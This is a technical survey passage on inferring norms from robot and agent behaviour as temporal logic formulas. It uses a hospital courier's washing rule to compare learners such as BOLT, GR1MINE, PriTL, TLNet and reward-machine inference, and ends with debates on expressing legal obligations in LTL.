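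Beyond size 8, the number of formulas becomes unmanageable, so BOLT stops adding temporal operators and only uses "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it already has. This requires only the first bit for each trace, which shows whether the whole trace satisfies the formula. BOLT keeps the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If none of them separates the sets, it splits the larger set in half, solves the two smaller problems and joins the answers. This always produces a separating formula if some combination of the stored formulas can separate the sets, but the result may not be the smallest such formula.

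Bathie and colleagues tested BOLT on 15,595 tasks, using sets of 5, 20 or 100 traces, each 16 to 64 steps long. With a 60-second limit, BOLT solved 14,374 tasks and Scarlet, the best earlier tool for ordinary processors, solved 11,468. BOLT was over 100 times faster than Scarlet on more than 70 per cent of the tasks, and its formulas were at least as small as Scarlet's in 98 per cent. An algorithm for graphics processors can't process traces of 64 steps or more, but it solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks it could handle, while BOLT solved 10,259 of them.

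A task counts as solved when the learned formula separates the two sets, even if it differs from the formula that generated them. By this standard, F wash solves the courier's task.

### The missing rejected traces

Recording a policy produces only accepted traces. If the set N of rejected traces is empty, the smallest formula that fits is *true*, which fits every policy. If N instead contains every trace the policy never produces, the only formula that separates the two sets is the strongest one true of the policy, including details of its timing and the layout of its environment. A norm is stronger than *true* but weaker than this formula, and the choice of rejected traces determines how strong the learned formula is.

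With the same three accepted courier traces, different rejected traces lead to different formulas:

| Rejected traces | Smallest separating formula |
|---|---|
| None | *true* |
| The three in the table above | F wash |
| The same, but with "wash, waste, corridor, ward" as the third | X F wash |
| Traces from a robot that shuttles between waste room and wash station | F ward |

In the third row, the robot washes before it visits the waste room, so F wash no longer separates the sets. The learner adds only a single X, giving "the robot washes at some point after the first step". Adding an accepted trace in which the robot visits the waste room and then parks would rule out both washing formulas. For the learner to return the norm, the traces must include a counterexample to every smaller formula, and whoever labels those counterexamples must already know the norm.

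A common substitute for recorded negative examples is to let a robot act at random and label all its traces as negative. This suits goals better than norms. The washing norm allows 43 per cent of all ten-step sequences. If a learner compares an obedient courier's traces with an equal number of random ones, the norm classifies all of the courier's traces correctly but only 57 per cent of the random ones, for an accuracy of about 79 per cent. A formula such as "the robot completes its deliveries" could easily score higher, since a robot acting at random seldom completes a delivery.

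Comparing two trained policies misses any norm that both follow. Methods that query or retrain policies can generate their own contrasting examples, but a passive learner depends on the traces it receives.

### Errors in the traces

Labelling functions make mistakes, and one wrong truth value in an accepted trace can rule out the correct formula. Earlier learners tolerate some wrongly classified traces but assume that the traces themselves are accurate. Fahim and colleagues instead replace each recorded trace with a group containing every trace that differs from it in at most k truth values. A formula fits a group if it correctly classifies at least one trace in it. A solver minimises the share of groups that the formula does not fit, and accepts a formula if this share is at most a chosen limit κ.

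The groups grow quickly. If 2 per cent of a labeller's labels are wrong, a trace with three propositions and 100 steps contains six errors on average. With k = 6, the group for a single trace has about a trillion members.

Fahim and colleagues tested the method on short traces from known formulas, changing a few truth values at random. One formula described an air conditioner that must be on in the step after a room is both hot and occupied:

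G((hot ∧ occupied) → X AC)

Fahim and colleagues compared three learners: an earlier one that tolerates misclassified traces, the same learner with a requirement that certain propositions appear in the formula, and their own. In ten tests with seven different formulas, no learner recovered the original. For the air conditioner, their own learner returned G(AC → occupied) in three of four tests. They consider this closer to the original than the other results, but it reverses trigger and response. The original formula requires cooling occupied rooms, while the learned one prohibits cooling empty rooms and is satisfied by an air conditioner that never switches on.

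Other results lost temporal operators. The learner returned ¬x₀, which concerns only the first step, instead of G ¬x₀ ("x₀ is never true"), and G(x₁ → x₀) instead of G(x₁ → G x₀). The limit κ probably contributes to this. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.25 in these tests, and a learner that may leave up to a quarter of the traces unexplained can often drop an operator. The method was also slow. It took between 6.5 and 73 seconds for the air conditioner, while the earlier learner with required propositions never took more than 2.3 seconds.

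### What the environment guarantees and what the agent does

An agent can often keep a norm only if its environment cooperates. If the wash station is out of order, the courier can't wash. Kouteili and colleagues learn formulas that separate the two sides, using a fragment of LTL called Generalized Reactivity of Rank 1, or GR(1). Its formulas have the form

(I ∧ G S ∧ GF J₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘ) → (I′ ∧ G S′ ∧ GF K₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Kₖ)

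The left side contains assumptions about the environment and the right side contains the agent's guarantees. I and I′ are conditions on the first step, S and S′ must hold at every step, and J and K must recur forever. For example, GF station_free → GF ¬dirty means that if the wash station becomes free again and again, the robot becomes clean again and again, so a robot whose station is permanently broken doesn't violate the formula.

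The tool GR1MINE keeps the temporal operators in these fixed positions and uses a SAT solver to fill in the conditions. It first allows only a few conditions with one proposition each, then gradually allows more of both. The user declares which propositions are controlled by the environment and which by the agent. Recurring assumptions may use only the environment's propositions, and recurring guarantees may use only the agent's.

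Kouteili and colleagues compared GR1MINE with ATLAS, a learner that accepts restrictions on the form of its formulas. Each task had 20 accepted and 20 rejected traces and a time limit of three minutes:

| Tasks solved | GR1MINE | ATLAS, any LTL formula | ATLAS, GR(1) form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hardware specifications in GR(1) | 60 | 33 | 22 |
| 60 specifications outside GR(1) | 38 | 18 | 1 |

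All 98 of GR1MINE's formulas were realisable, which means that a controller can satisfy each of them whatever the environment does. Without the restriction, 12 of ATLAS's 51 formulas were unrealisable. In one case it returned F x₁₆, where x₁₆ is a request signal that only the environment can send. As a norm, this formula would oblige an agent to make the environment send the request.

Realisability is a useful check on an extracted norm, but it doesn't show that the norm is the right one. Kouteili and colleagues report how many formulas separate the traces and are realisable, but not how many match the original specification. They also generated half of the rejected traces by looking for runs that satisfy that specification's assumptions and violate its guarantees, which is impossible for a policy whose norms are unknown.

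Recorded runs are finite, but GR1MINE expects infinite traces, each made up of an opening and a loop that repeats forever. On a finite trace, GF K means only that K holds at the end, so a user who has recorded a courier's shift must decide which part of it would repeat.

### Comparing strategies by probability

A policy that occasionally slips produces some traces that break the norms it usually follows. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares whole policies rather than single traces. Its tool, PriTL, takes two sets of Markov chains, one for desirable policies and one for undesirable ones. Each chain describes one policy acting in a known environment. PriTL returns formulas such as P>0.9[G ¬h], which means "with probability above 0.9, h never happens".

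PriTL enumerates LTL formulas from the smallest upwards, and a model checker computes the probability that each chain satisfies each one. For a given formula, p is the lowest probability among the desirable strategies and q is the highest among the undesirable ones. If p − q exceeds 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with the threshold (p + q)/2. For example, if the desirable couriers keep the washing norm with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.97, and the undesirable ones with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.75, the gap is 0.20 and the norm qualifies with a threshold of 0.85. If no single formula has a large enough gap, PriTL combines several with "and" and "or".

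PriTL is guaranteed to find a consistent formula if a single probabilistic formula within its limits on size, nesting and probability gap can separate the sets. If it finds none, no such formula exists within those limits.

Roy and colleagues tested PriTL on strategies for an 8 × 8 version of Frozen Lake, where the agent often slips sideways. The map has two campsites, a and b, and several holes, h. Each test used ten desirable and ten undesirable strategies for each task listed:

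| Task of desirable strategies | Task of undesirable strategies | Learned formula | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a | P>0.76[G ¬h] | 1.8 |
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a, or G ¬h | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 3.4 |
| FG a ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.49[FG a] or P>0.49[GF a] | 4.9 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h, or F b ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

The desirable strategies in the top two rows learned the same task, but the formulas differ because the undesirable strategies differ. In the bottom two rows, all the strategies learned to avoid holes, and the resulting formulas do not prohibit them. In the third row, two formulas with different meanings also tie, one for staying at the campsite for good and one for repeatedly returning to it forever.

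PriTL can lose the order of events in the same way. Roy and colleagues trained strategies to visit campsite a and then campsite b, and compared good ones with less successful ones. From ten strategies in total, PriTL learned only that the good ones reach b with high probability. From larger samples, it learned that they reach both campsites, but not that they reach a first. The less successful strategies presumably failed to reach the campsites, so the order wasn't needed to tell the two groups apart.

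### TLNet

The methods described so far treat a proposition as either true or false. Signal temporal logic is better suited to the continuous measurements, such as distances, that robots often work with. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025) train a neural network, TLNet, whose weights can be read as a formula. TLNet describes a policy by a task that the policy eventually completes and a constraint that it always satisfies.

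Weighted signal temporal logic (wSTL) attaches an importance weight to each part of a formula. Its basic statements, called predicates, have the form f(s) ≥ c, for example "the distance to the chaser is at least one metre". The robustness r of a predicate measures how far the state is on the right side of the threshold, and is negative on the wrong side. In ordinary STL, the robustness of "a and b" is the smaller of the two values. TLNet replaces this minimum with a smooth weighted average that gives low values more influence:

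r(and) = Σ wᵢ rᵢ exp(−rᵢ/σ) / Σ wᵢ exp(−rᵢ/σ), with σ = 0.5

"Always" uses the same formula across time steps, with equal weights. "Or" and "eventually" use it without the minus signs, which gives high values more influence. Because these functions are smooth, ordinary gradient-based training can adjust the weights.

Smoothing also changes the meaning of the formula. Suppose a predicate has robustness 0.5 at 99 steps of a 100-step run and −0.5 at the remaining step. The run violates "always", and its exact robustness is −0.5. The smooth version gives about +0.43, so TLNet would count the run as satisfying the constraint. A norm that forbids even a single entry into the ward needs the exact version.

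For N predicates, the network represents formulas of the form

F[⋀ᵢ ⋁ⱼ wᵢⱼ ψⱼ] ∧ G[⋀ᵢ ⋁ⱼ w′ᵢⱼ ψⱼ]

where i runs from 1 to N and j runs over the N predicates and their negations. The input is the robustness of every predicate and every negation at each step. One layer computes the "or" groups, the next joins them with "and", and another applies F and G across time. The output layer joins the two halves with equal weights of 0.5. In principle, each "or" group has a weight of its own as well, but Yuasa and colleagues prove that these can be multiplied into the weights inside the group. With eight predicates, that leaves 256 weights to learn.

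The training data are 500 runs of the policy, labelled +1, and 500 runs of a robot that moves at random, labelled −1. For a run with label l and output r, the classification loss is exp(−lr), which is small when r has the same sign as l and is large in absolute value.

Three steps keep the formula short. Before training, a filter computes the shares of runs in which each predicate is always, sometimes or never true, and drops predicates whose shares are too similar for the policy and the random robot. During training, the loss includes two penalties, one for using the same predicate in both the task and the constraint, and one for repeating a predicate across "or" groups. After training, TLNet repeatedly removes the smallest weights, rescales the others and retrains.

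The filter ignores order, which is a serious weakness for temporal norms. Suppose the courier and a random robot both visit the waste room, the wash station and the ward at some point in every shift. Each predicate is then "sometimes true" in all runs of both sets. The filter would delete all three predicates, although the order of the visits distinguishes the obedient courier from the random robot.

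#### Three measures of a good explanation

Yuasa and colleagues argue that classification accuracy is a poor measure of how well a formula explains a policy, so they define three more measures. Each is an average over the two expected clauses, F and G, and a missing clause scores 0.

- Conciseness is 1/m for a clause with m predicates.
- Consistency compares the formulas from repeated training runs. It is the share of runs that produced the most common version of a clause, divided by the number of different versions. If six of ten runs agree on one version and the other four agree on another, the score is 0.6/2 = 0.3.
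- Strictness is 1/(P − C + D), where P is the number of available predicates including negations, C is the number of "and" operators in the clause and D is the number of "or" operators.

Strictness measures the form of a clause, not how much behaviour it rules out. With P = 16, "always a" scores 1/16 and "always (a and b)" scores 1/15, even if b is true in every state.

#### Results in three environments

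The tests covered seven policies. Five played capture the flag on a grid. Four of these were trained with the same reward against opponents that behaved differently, and the fifth was trained without the reward for eliminating its opponent. Of the other two policies, one controlled a robot arm that had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle, and one steered a robot to a goal while a chaser pursued it. Yuasa and colleagues supplied eight to ten predicates for each environment, including some irrelevant ones. They compared TLNet with two earlier neural methods, NN-TLI and STONE. These are the most frequent TLNet formulas for three of the policies, with the consistency of all three methods:

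| Policy | Eventually | Always | TLNet | NN-TLI | STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, attacking opponent | agent at enemy flag | agent at enemy flag (0.30) or opponent not at agent's flag (0.70) | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Block pushing | block at target | gripper at block (0.41) or block at target (0.59) | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Navigation | robot at goal | robot not at chaser | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

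The STONE column refers to the version that keeps the three largest weights. On each of the seven policies, the methods' accuracies were within two percentage points of each other, and overall they ranged from 87 to 99 per cent. TLNet's formulas were the most concise, scoring between 0.38 and 0.48, while no baseline scored above 0.31. These conciseness scores are useful only for comparison, because the published definition gives 0.5 for a formula with a single predicate in one of the two clauses, but STONE received 0.25 for such formulas.

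Only TLNet found the correct constraint for the navigation policy. For block pushing, it found the task but missed the rule that the gripper must not touch the obstacle. Yuasa and colleagues suspect that the sampled runs contained too few contacts with the obstacle. If a robot moving at random rarely touches the obstacle, avoiding it doesn't distinguish the trained policy from random movement, so the learned formula omits the rule.

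STONE's formula for the same policy was "the block is always at the target". This can't be true, because the robot has to push the block there first, yet the formula classified 97 per cent of the runs correctly. Smoothing is a likely reason. TLNet's smooth operators build on STONE's, and smoothing can give "always" a positive score when the block spends most of a run at the target.

The weights seem to capture differences between policies. Protecting the agent's own flag had a weight of 0.70 against an opponent that always attacked and 0.56 against one that switched between attack and defence. When Yuasa and colleagues removed the reward for eliminating the attacking opponent, the formula barely changed, with a weight of 0.69. They argue that the agent must still eliminate this opponent to win, so the best policy should stay the same. A formula based only on the reward function might have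 changed.

In a test on one capture-the-flag policy, every simplification step helped. Removing the filter lowered consistency from 0.33 to 0.18, and removing pruning lowered conciseness from 0.41 to 0.15 and accuracy from 95 to 78 per cent.

### Which norms can come out

Even with ideal traces, a learner can return a norm only if its formulas can have the right shape. Besides the washing norm, a stricter hospital might require the robot to wash within two steps of leaving waste behind:

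G(waste → X(wash ∨ X wash))

The methods differ in which of these two norms they can express with the settings used in their tests:

| Method | Possible formulas | Washing norm | Two-step deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT encoding, including the version for noisy traces | any LTL formula small enough for the solver | yes | yes |
| BOLT | any LTLf formula up to size 8, and combinations of these with "and" and "or" | yes | no |
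| GR1MINE | the fixed GR(1) form | only with a *dirty* proposition | only with an extra proposition |
| PriTL | probability thresholds on LTL formulas up to size 10, with temporal operators nested at most two deep | yes | no |
| TLNet | one F clause and one G clause without nesting | only with a *dirty* predicate | no |

The washing norm just fits within BOLT's limit of eight nodes. BOLT has no weak until, but it has "release", where φ R ψ means that ψ holds up to and including the first step where φ holds, or throughout if φ never does. Because the robot can't be in two places at once, the norm is equivalent to G(¬waste ∨ (wash R ¬ward)), which has eight nodes. The deadline formula has nine when written with "or" in place of the arrow, and each further step of delay adds three. BOLT can't assemble the deadline formula from smaller ones either, because the "or" has to go inside G, and BOLT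 only adds operators on the outside when it combines formulas. A user can raise the limit, but more tasks then run out of time.

PriTL limits how deeply temporal operators can be nested, so it cannot express the two-step deadline, which puts one X ("next") inside another and both inside G ("always"). GR1MINE allows conditions on the present step and the next one, so it can express "wash in the next step". To express the two-step deadline, it needs an added proposition that records whether the robot was in the waste room one step ago.

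TLNet has the most restrictive formula structure. It can return "never dirty and in the ward at once", but only if a person has already encoded the relevant history in the predicate *dirty*. Signal temporal logic has explicit time bounds that would suit deadlines, but TLNet always applies F and G to the entire run.

Other STL learners start from a template that a person supplies and fit only the numbers. Given G(waste → F[0,T] wash), "after every visit to the waste room, wash within T seconds", the algorithm searches for T. It can do this without rejected traces if it chooses the tightest value that fits. *TLINet* (2024) cites a similar tool, TeLEx, which learns STL formulas from positive examples and scores them by tightness. If the courier took 12, 19 and 23 seconds to wash on three occasions, the tightest T is 23. This is only the courier's slowest recorded time, and the hospital's rule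 might allow 30 seconds or set no deadline.

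## Finding the formula whose best policy matches the learned one

A passive learner has only a sample of the policy's runs, and someone must also choose rejected runs for it. The inverse approach needs no rejected runs. It trains a new agent to satisfy a candidate formula, then compares that agent's actions with those of the policy being explained (the target policy). The formula is a good explanation if the two act alike.

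This test eliminates many formulas that are true but uninformative. Every run of the courier satisfies G(ward → ward), but an agent trained on that formula has no reason to do anything in particular, so it won't act like the courier. The washing norm alone also fails, because an agent trained on it could stay at its dock all night. A successful candidate has to include the courier's goals as well as its norms, but not the floor plan, since the new agent moves around the same building.

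The comparison can also cover states that the policy rarely visits. Suppose the courier must finish a fixed round, from the waste room to the ward to the dock, in as few steps as possible. One wash station is on the way to the ward, and another is a short detour from the dock. All the courier's runs satisfy both of these formulas:

- G(waste → (¬ward W wash)), "after waste, stay out of the ward until you have washed"
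- G(waste → F wash), "after waste, wash at some point"

An agent trained on either formula, with the round as its goal, washes at the first station because that is quickest. If a simulated run instead starts at the ward door with a dirty robot, the agent trained on the washing norm turns back, while the other goes in and washes near the dock if that takes fewer steps than turning back. The target policy's choice at the door shows which formula fits better, even if no recorded run contains this situation. However, that choice may be arbitrary if the target policy's training never covered anything similar.

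### A search that trains an agent for every candidate

Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, turned this idea into a search. Their candidates have the form F(task) ∧ G(constraint), which the same researchers later used in TLNet. The search has seven steps:

1. Choose a random candidate. Every available predicate must appear exactly once, in either the task or the constraint. With N predicates, a string of 3N + 2 bits encodes the formula. Each predicate has one bit for negation, one for its half of the formula and one for its group within that half. The last two bits determine how "and" and "or" combine the groups.
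2. Turn the candidate into an automaton, run it alongside the environment and train an agent by reinforcement learning. The agent gains reward when the automaton advances and loses reward when it enters a state from which the formula can no longer come true. Robustness values set the size of both.
3. Train up to three agents in this way, because several policies may satisfy a formula equally well, and keep the one whose actions are most random. Discard the candidate if its agent earns almost nothing, which suggests that the formula is impossible to satisfy in this environment.
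4. Score the candidate by comparing its agent with the target policy in a random sample of states.
5. Score every neighbour, meaning every formula whose string differs in one bit, and move to the best one.
6. If no neighbour is better, also try the neighbours with "and" and "or" rearranged. If that fails, explore the surroundings of up to three of the best neighbours, even though they score worse than the current formula.
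7. Stop when nothing improves or after ten moves. Then restart from another random candidate, and at the end return the best formula from all the searches.

The score is a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. For the candidate's agent π_φ and the target policy π, the divergence in state s is

D(s) = Σₐ π_φ(a | s) ln [π_φ(a | s) / π(a | s)]

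The divergence between two policies in a state is zero if both choose each action with the same probability. Suppose the target courier enters the ward dirty with probability 0.01. An agent that does so with probability 0.02 has a divergence of about 0.004 at the door, and one that does so with probability 0.9 has a divergence of about 3.8. States where the target policy strongly prefers one action get more weight, and states where it chooses all actions with equal probability get none.

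### Results and cost

Yuasa and colleagues tested the search on capture the flag, on parking a car without hitting a wall or another car, and on steering a robot to a goal past hazards and a vase. They trained three of the four target policies on a known formula, so they could check whether the search recovered it. The last column assumes that the searches did not reuse each other's agents:

| Target policy | Possible formulas | Searches | Searches that found the formula | Formulas tried, all searches | Agents trained |
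|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | 640 | 10 | 2 | 529 | 1,587 |
| Parking | 96 | 8 | 3 | 257 | 771 |
| Navigation, trained on a formula | 96 | 8 | 6 | 197 | 197 |
| Navigation, trained on another reward | 96 | 8 | no known formula | 227 | 227 |

In all three cases with a known formula, that formula had the best score, so the overall search succeeded even though many individual searches got stuck. For parking, the overall search failed when Yuasa and colleagues removed the weights or either method of widening the search. But the eight parking searches tried 257 formulas in total, and only 96 exist, so training agents once for every candidate would have taken less computation. Local search is more useful with larger vocabularies, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of predicates.

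The computation needed for training is a general obstacle to this approach. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) considers choosing an agent's external memory by how much reward the best policy can earn with it. The paper calls this criterion desirable but leaves it to future work, because applying it requires computing an optimal policy for every candidate memory.

Recovering the known formulas was also an easy test, because the search trained its agents the same way as the target. In parking and navigation, the correct formula had a divergence of 0.00. Two independently trained networks would rarely match so closely, so the search probably repeated the target's training run.

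Wrong formulas can be badly misleading. Two parking searches ended with a formula whose task was to come close to the other car. Yuasa and colleagues suggest that it captures the target policy's occasional collisions. That may be true, but the formula describes those accidental collisions as if they were the policy's goal.

The navigation policy trained on another reward is the most realistic test. Its reward depended on the distance to the goal and on reaching the goal or a hazard, and hitting the vase cost nothing. The searches ended with three formulas:

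| Formula | Weighted divergence (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| F(goal ∨ ¬vase) ∧ G ¬hazard | 3.0501 |
| F ¬goal ∧ G(¬hazard ∨ ¬vase) | 3.0504 |
| F(goal ∨ hazard) ∧ G ¬vase | 3.0508 |

The top formula correctly prohibits hazards. The bottom one prohibits the vase instead and accepts a hazard as a destination, yet its score is only 0.02 per cent worse. With one agent trained per candidate, chance differences in training could easily reverse this order. The task in the top formula is also nearly trivial, because a robot that starts away from the vase satisfies F(goal ∨ ¬vase) at its first step. Yuasa and colleagues explain that the method can't leave out a predicate, so the vase had to appear somewhere in the formula.

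Like TLNet, the search can't return the courier's washing norm unless a person supplies a *dirty* predicate, because its candidate formulas have no temporal operators inside G. The search could include such operators, since an agent can train on any LTL formula that an automaton can track, but this would add many candidates, each with its own training runs. The method also assumes that the target policy depends only on the current state. For a recurrent courier, the comparison would have to include its memory, for example the node of an extracted controller.

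### Violation cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid training an agent for every formula. They calculate how well the demonstrated behaviour serves each candidate, using a known model of the environment. Their measure, violation cost, is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one must delete from a run to make the formula true:

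Viol(τ) = min Σ γᵗ, summed over the deleted steps t

Suppose a courier robot goes from the waste room (step 0) through the corridor (step 1) into the ward (step 2) without washing, and γ is 0.9. Deleting the ward step gives a cost of 0.9² = 0.81 and deleting the waste step gives a cost of 1, so the violation cost is the smaller value, 0.81. If the robot stays in the ward for two steps, deleting both gives 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54, so the violation cost is now 1, from deleting the waste step. It remains 1 however much longer the robot stays. The measure therefore suits norms such as "keep the room clean" better than norms with a trigger.

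A candidate formula's score is the violation cost of the demonstrations minus that of an agent that acts at random, so lower is better. A tautology is never violated, so it scores 0. The search minimises both the score and the number of symbols in the formula, and it returns every formula that no other candidate beats on both.

Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate the score in two ways. The state-based version uses only the states the demonstrator visited. The action-based version computes the expected violation cost of an agent that picks at random among the actions the demonstrator took in each situation. A situation includes the state of the formula's automaton, so the agent can act differently in the same place after different histories.

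The search used genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates a population of formulas and keeps the best. Each run had 100 formulas, all beginning with G, and lasted 50 generations. There were 20 runs for each version of the score in two small environments.

SlimChance has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state with probability 0.01, and "don't try" never does. The demonstrator always tried, because its formula was G good, but it reached the good state only once in three runs of ten steps. With the state-based score, 18 of the 20 searches returned "always false", which nothing can satisfy, and the other two returned G good. With the action-based score, all 20 returned G good, which shows that an agent's actions can reveal a goal it almost never achieves.

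In CleaningWorld, which has 77 states, a robot must vacuum a room and recharge its battery. The demonstrator followed G((X vacuum) U roomClean), roughly "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The algorithm generated this formula, but every search returned G roomClean and GF roomClean instead. Both are shorter, and GF roomClean also has a better violation-cost score. According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, these formulas produce the same behaviour as the demonstrator's and arguably describe it better. Even in this tiny world, inference with the action-based score took about nine hours.

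### Weights of conflicting norms

When norms conflict, behaviour also depends on how important each one is. Kasenberg and Scheutz's planning method multiplies each norm's violation cost by its weight and minimises the total. In one scenario, a vacuum robot finds broken glass while a person is probably on the phone. Vacuuming up the glass would damage the robot, giving a total of 200. Warning the person and leaving the glass gives an expected total of 103.96, nearly all of it for the dirty floor, so the robot warns the person even though this would probably interrupt a call.

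Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, reverse this calculation. A person supplies the norms as LTL formulas, and the algorithm infers the weights from demonstrations. For any set of weights w, it computes the expected violation cost of each action and defines a policy that favours cheap actions:

π_w(a | s) ∝ exp(−β Viol_w(s, a))

With a large β, this policy nearly always takes the lowest-cost action. The algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated actions and this policy. The weights must add up to 1 because multiplying them all by the same number would not change the behaviour.

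In the test, an agent started in the bottom-left corner of a 3 × 3 grid. One norm was to be in the good cell in the top-left corner at all times, and another was never to be in the bad cell between the two. Two distractor norms required the opposite, and the demonstrator gave them no weight. The demonstrator's route depended on the ratio of the avoidance weight to the good-cell weight:

| Demonstrated behaviour | Ratios that produce it | True ratio | Inferred ratio |
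|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Goes through the centre | 1.82 to 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Goes round by the right-hand edge | 9.5 to 14 | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Ignores the good cell | above 14 | 15.7 | no weight on the good cell |

The inferred weights fall in the correct range every time. They may not match the demonstrator's weights exactly, because every ratio within a range leads to the same route. In the last case, the algorithm also put a weight of 0.066 on *avoiding* the good cell, a norm that the demonstrator didn't have. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes the method impractical for real systems.

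### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads propositions and outputs rewards. Its nodes store the relevant history, so the reward for entering the ward can depend on whether the courier has washed. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer such machines from a policy without observing rewards or nodes.

They start from a table of the policy's action probabilities for each state and each sequence of propositions that can lead there. If two sequences lead to the same state but the action probabilities differ, the machine must end up in a different node after each, much as L* separates histories that lead to different answers. A SAT solver looks for a machine that satisfies all such constraints, starting with one node and adding more as needed. The courier's machine would need two nodes, one for *clean* and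 one for *dirty*. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards that make the policy optimal.

The method can't always recover the original machine. Two machines are policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies have the same action probabilities after every possible history. No method that sees only the policy and the environment can distinguish them. But *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* proves that the algorithm always returns a machine equivalent to the true one if its table covers histories of length

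|S| · u²

where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. The proof runs the true machine and the learned machine side by side. A state and a pair of nodes have at most |S| · u² combinations, so any longer history repeats one. Cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same place. If the machines disagree anywhere, they therefore already disagree on a history within the limit.

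For a hospital with 10,000 states and a machine with two nodes, the limit is 40,000 steps, and there are an enormous number of histories that long. Much shorter histories are often enough. In a task of stacking blocks in three specified arrangements, with 60 states and a three-node machine, the limit was 540 steps, but histories of nine steps were enough to identify the machine except for the names of its nodes.

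In a variant of that task, the learned policy was not enough to identify the true machine. The robot had to reach arrangement a and then b without passing through a forbidden arrangement, d. Success earned a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random. The policy therefore looked the same after success as after a violation. With up to four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 machines that fit. With three nodes, it found only one, up to renaming, but the true machine had four.

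These results assume that a person supplies the labelling function. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, removes this requirement by having the solver find the labels together with the machine. The same limit on history length applies, and an active version needs less data because it selects which histories to extend. For the courier, the solver could find that one group of states switches the memory on and another switches it off. It would label these groups 1 and 2, but a person would still have to recognise them as *waste* and *wash*.

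### Two formulas, one best policy

Ambiguity would remain even with unlimited computation and a perfect vocabulary. Suppose the hospital has a kitchen at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the courier never delivers there. Compare these two norms:

- G(waste → (¬ward W wash))
- G(waste → (¬(ward ∨ kitchen) W wash))

The longer norm also keeps a dirty robot out of the kitchen. But the courier's goal is to finish its round quickly, and entering the kitchen doesn't help, whether the robot is clean or dirty. So both norms lead to the same best policy, even at the kitchen door and in other places the courier never goes. Starting simulated runs in unusual states can't distinguish these two norms, although it did distinguish the washing norm from G(waste → F wash).

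A preference for short formulas would select the norm without the kitchen. This preference is a reasonable convention, but it isn't evidence about the hospital's rules or the designer's intentions. In CleaningWorld, GF roomClean was shorter than the demonstrator's actual formula and also scored better on violation cost, so combining the two criteria can still select the wrong formula.

Action probabilities can sometimes carry more information. Shehab and colleagues assume that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such a courier would occasionally enter the kitchen. If the reward penalised entering while dirty, the courier would enter less often when dirty, and exact probabilities would reveal the difference. This works only if the developers trained the policy with that objective and training came close to the optimum. A policy that always takes the best action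 would not show this difference.

The other remedy is to change the environment. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could invent new environments or dilemmas and observe how the demonstrator acts. In a simulator, a developer could add a kitchen delivery straight after a visit to the waste room. If the courier enters the kitchen without washing, it does not follow the longer norm. If it washes first, the longer norm gains some support, but a network that has only delivered to the ward may treat every delivery as a ward delivery.

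## Obligations, permissions and violations in temporal logic

Suppose a search returns G(waste → (¬ward W wash)) for the courier, and tests in altered hospitals support it. The formula separates the runs that keep the washing rule from those that break it. But a norm also remains in force after the robot has broken it, may be overridden by an exception or a more important norm, and may create new duties when it is broken. Logicians disagree about whether temporal logic can express any of these features.

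### Governatori's privacy law

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable for norms. An agent can violate an obligation without any contradiction arising, and it can sometimes make amends, after which the law still counts its conduct as legal, though less than ideal. Governatori illustrates this with a fictional privacy law:

- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
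- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information without permission to collect personal information.

An organisation with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. This excuses the collection of personal information, but the organisation never had permission for it, so its collection of medical information remains illegal. Governatori presented the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and they all agreed.

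Governatori then translates the law into LTL, with G for prohibitions and F for permissions. F seems a natural choice, because it relates to G as permission relates to obligation. If A stands for collecting personal information and D for collecting medical information, the third rule becomes two formulas:

G ¬A → G ¬D

F A → F D

The organisation collected personal information, so G ¬A is false and the first formula is true. It also collected medical information, so F D and the second formula are both true. The formulas for the other two rules are also true, so this translation classifies an illegal run as lawful.

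Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". With C for a court order and B for destroying the information, they describe the possible runs instead:

| Type of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant: every illegal collection of personal information is followed by its destruction | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
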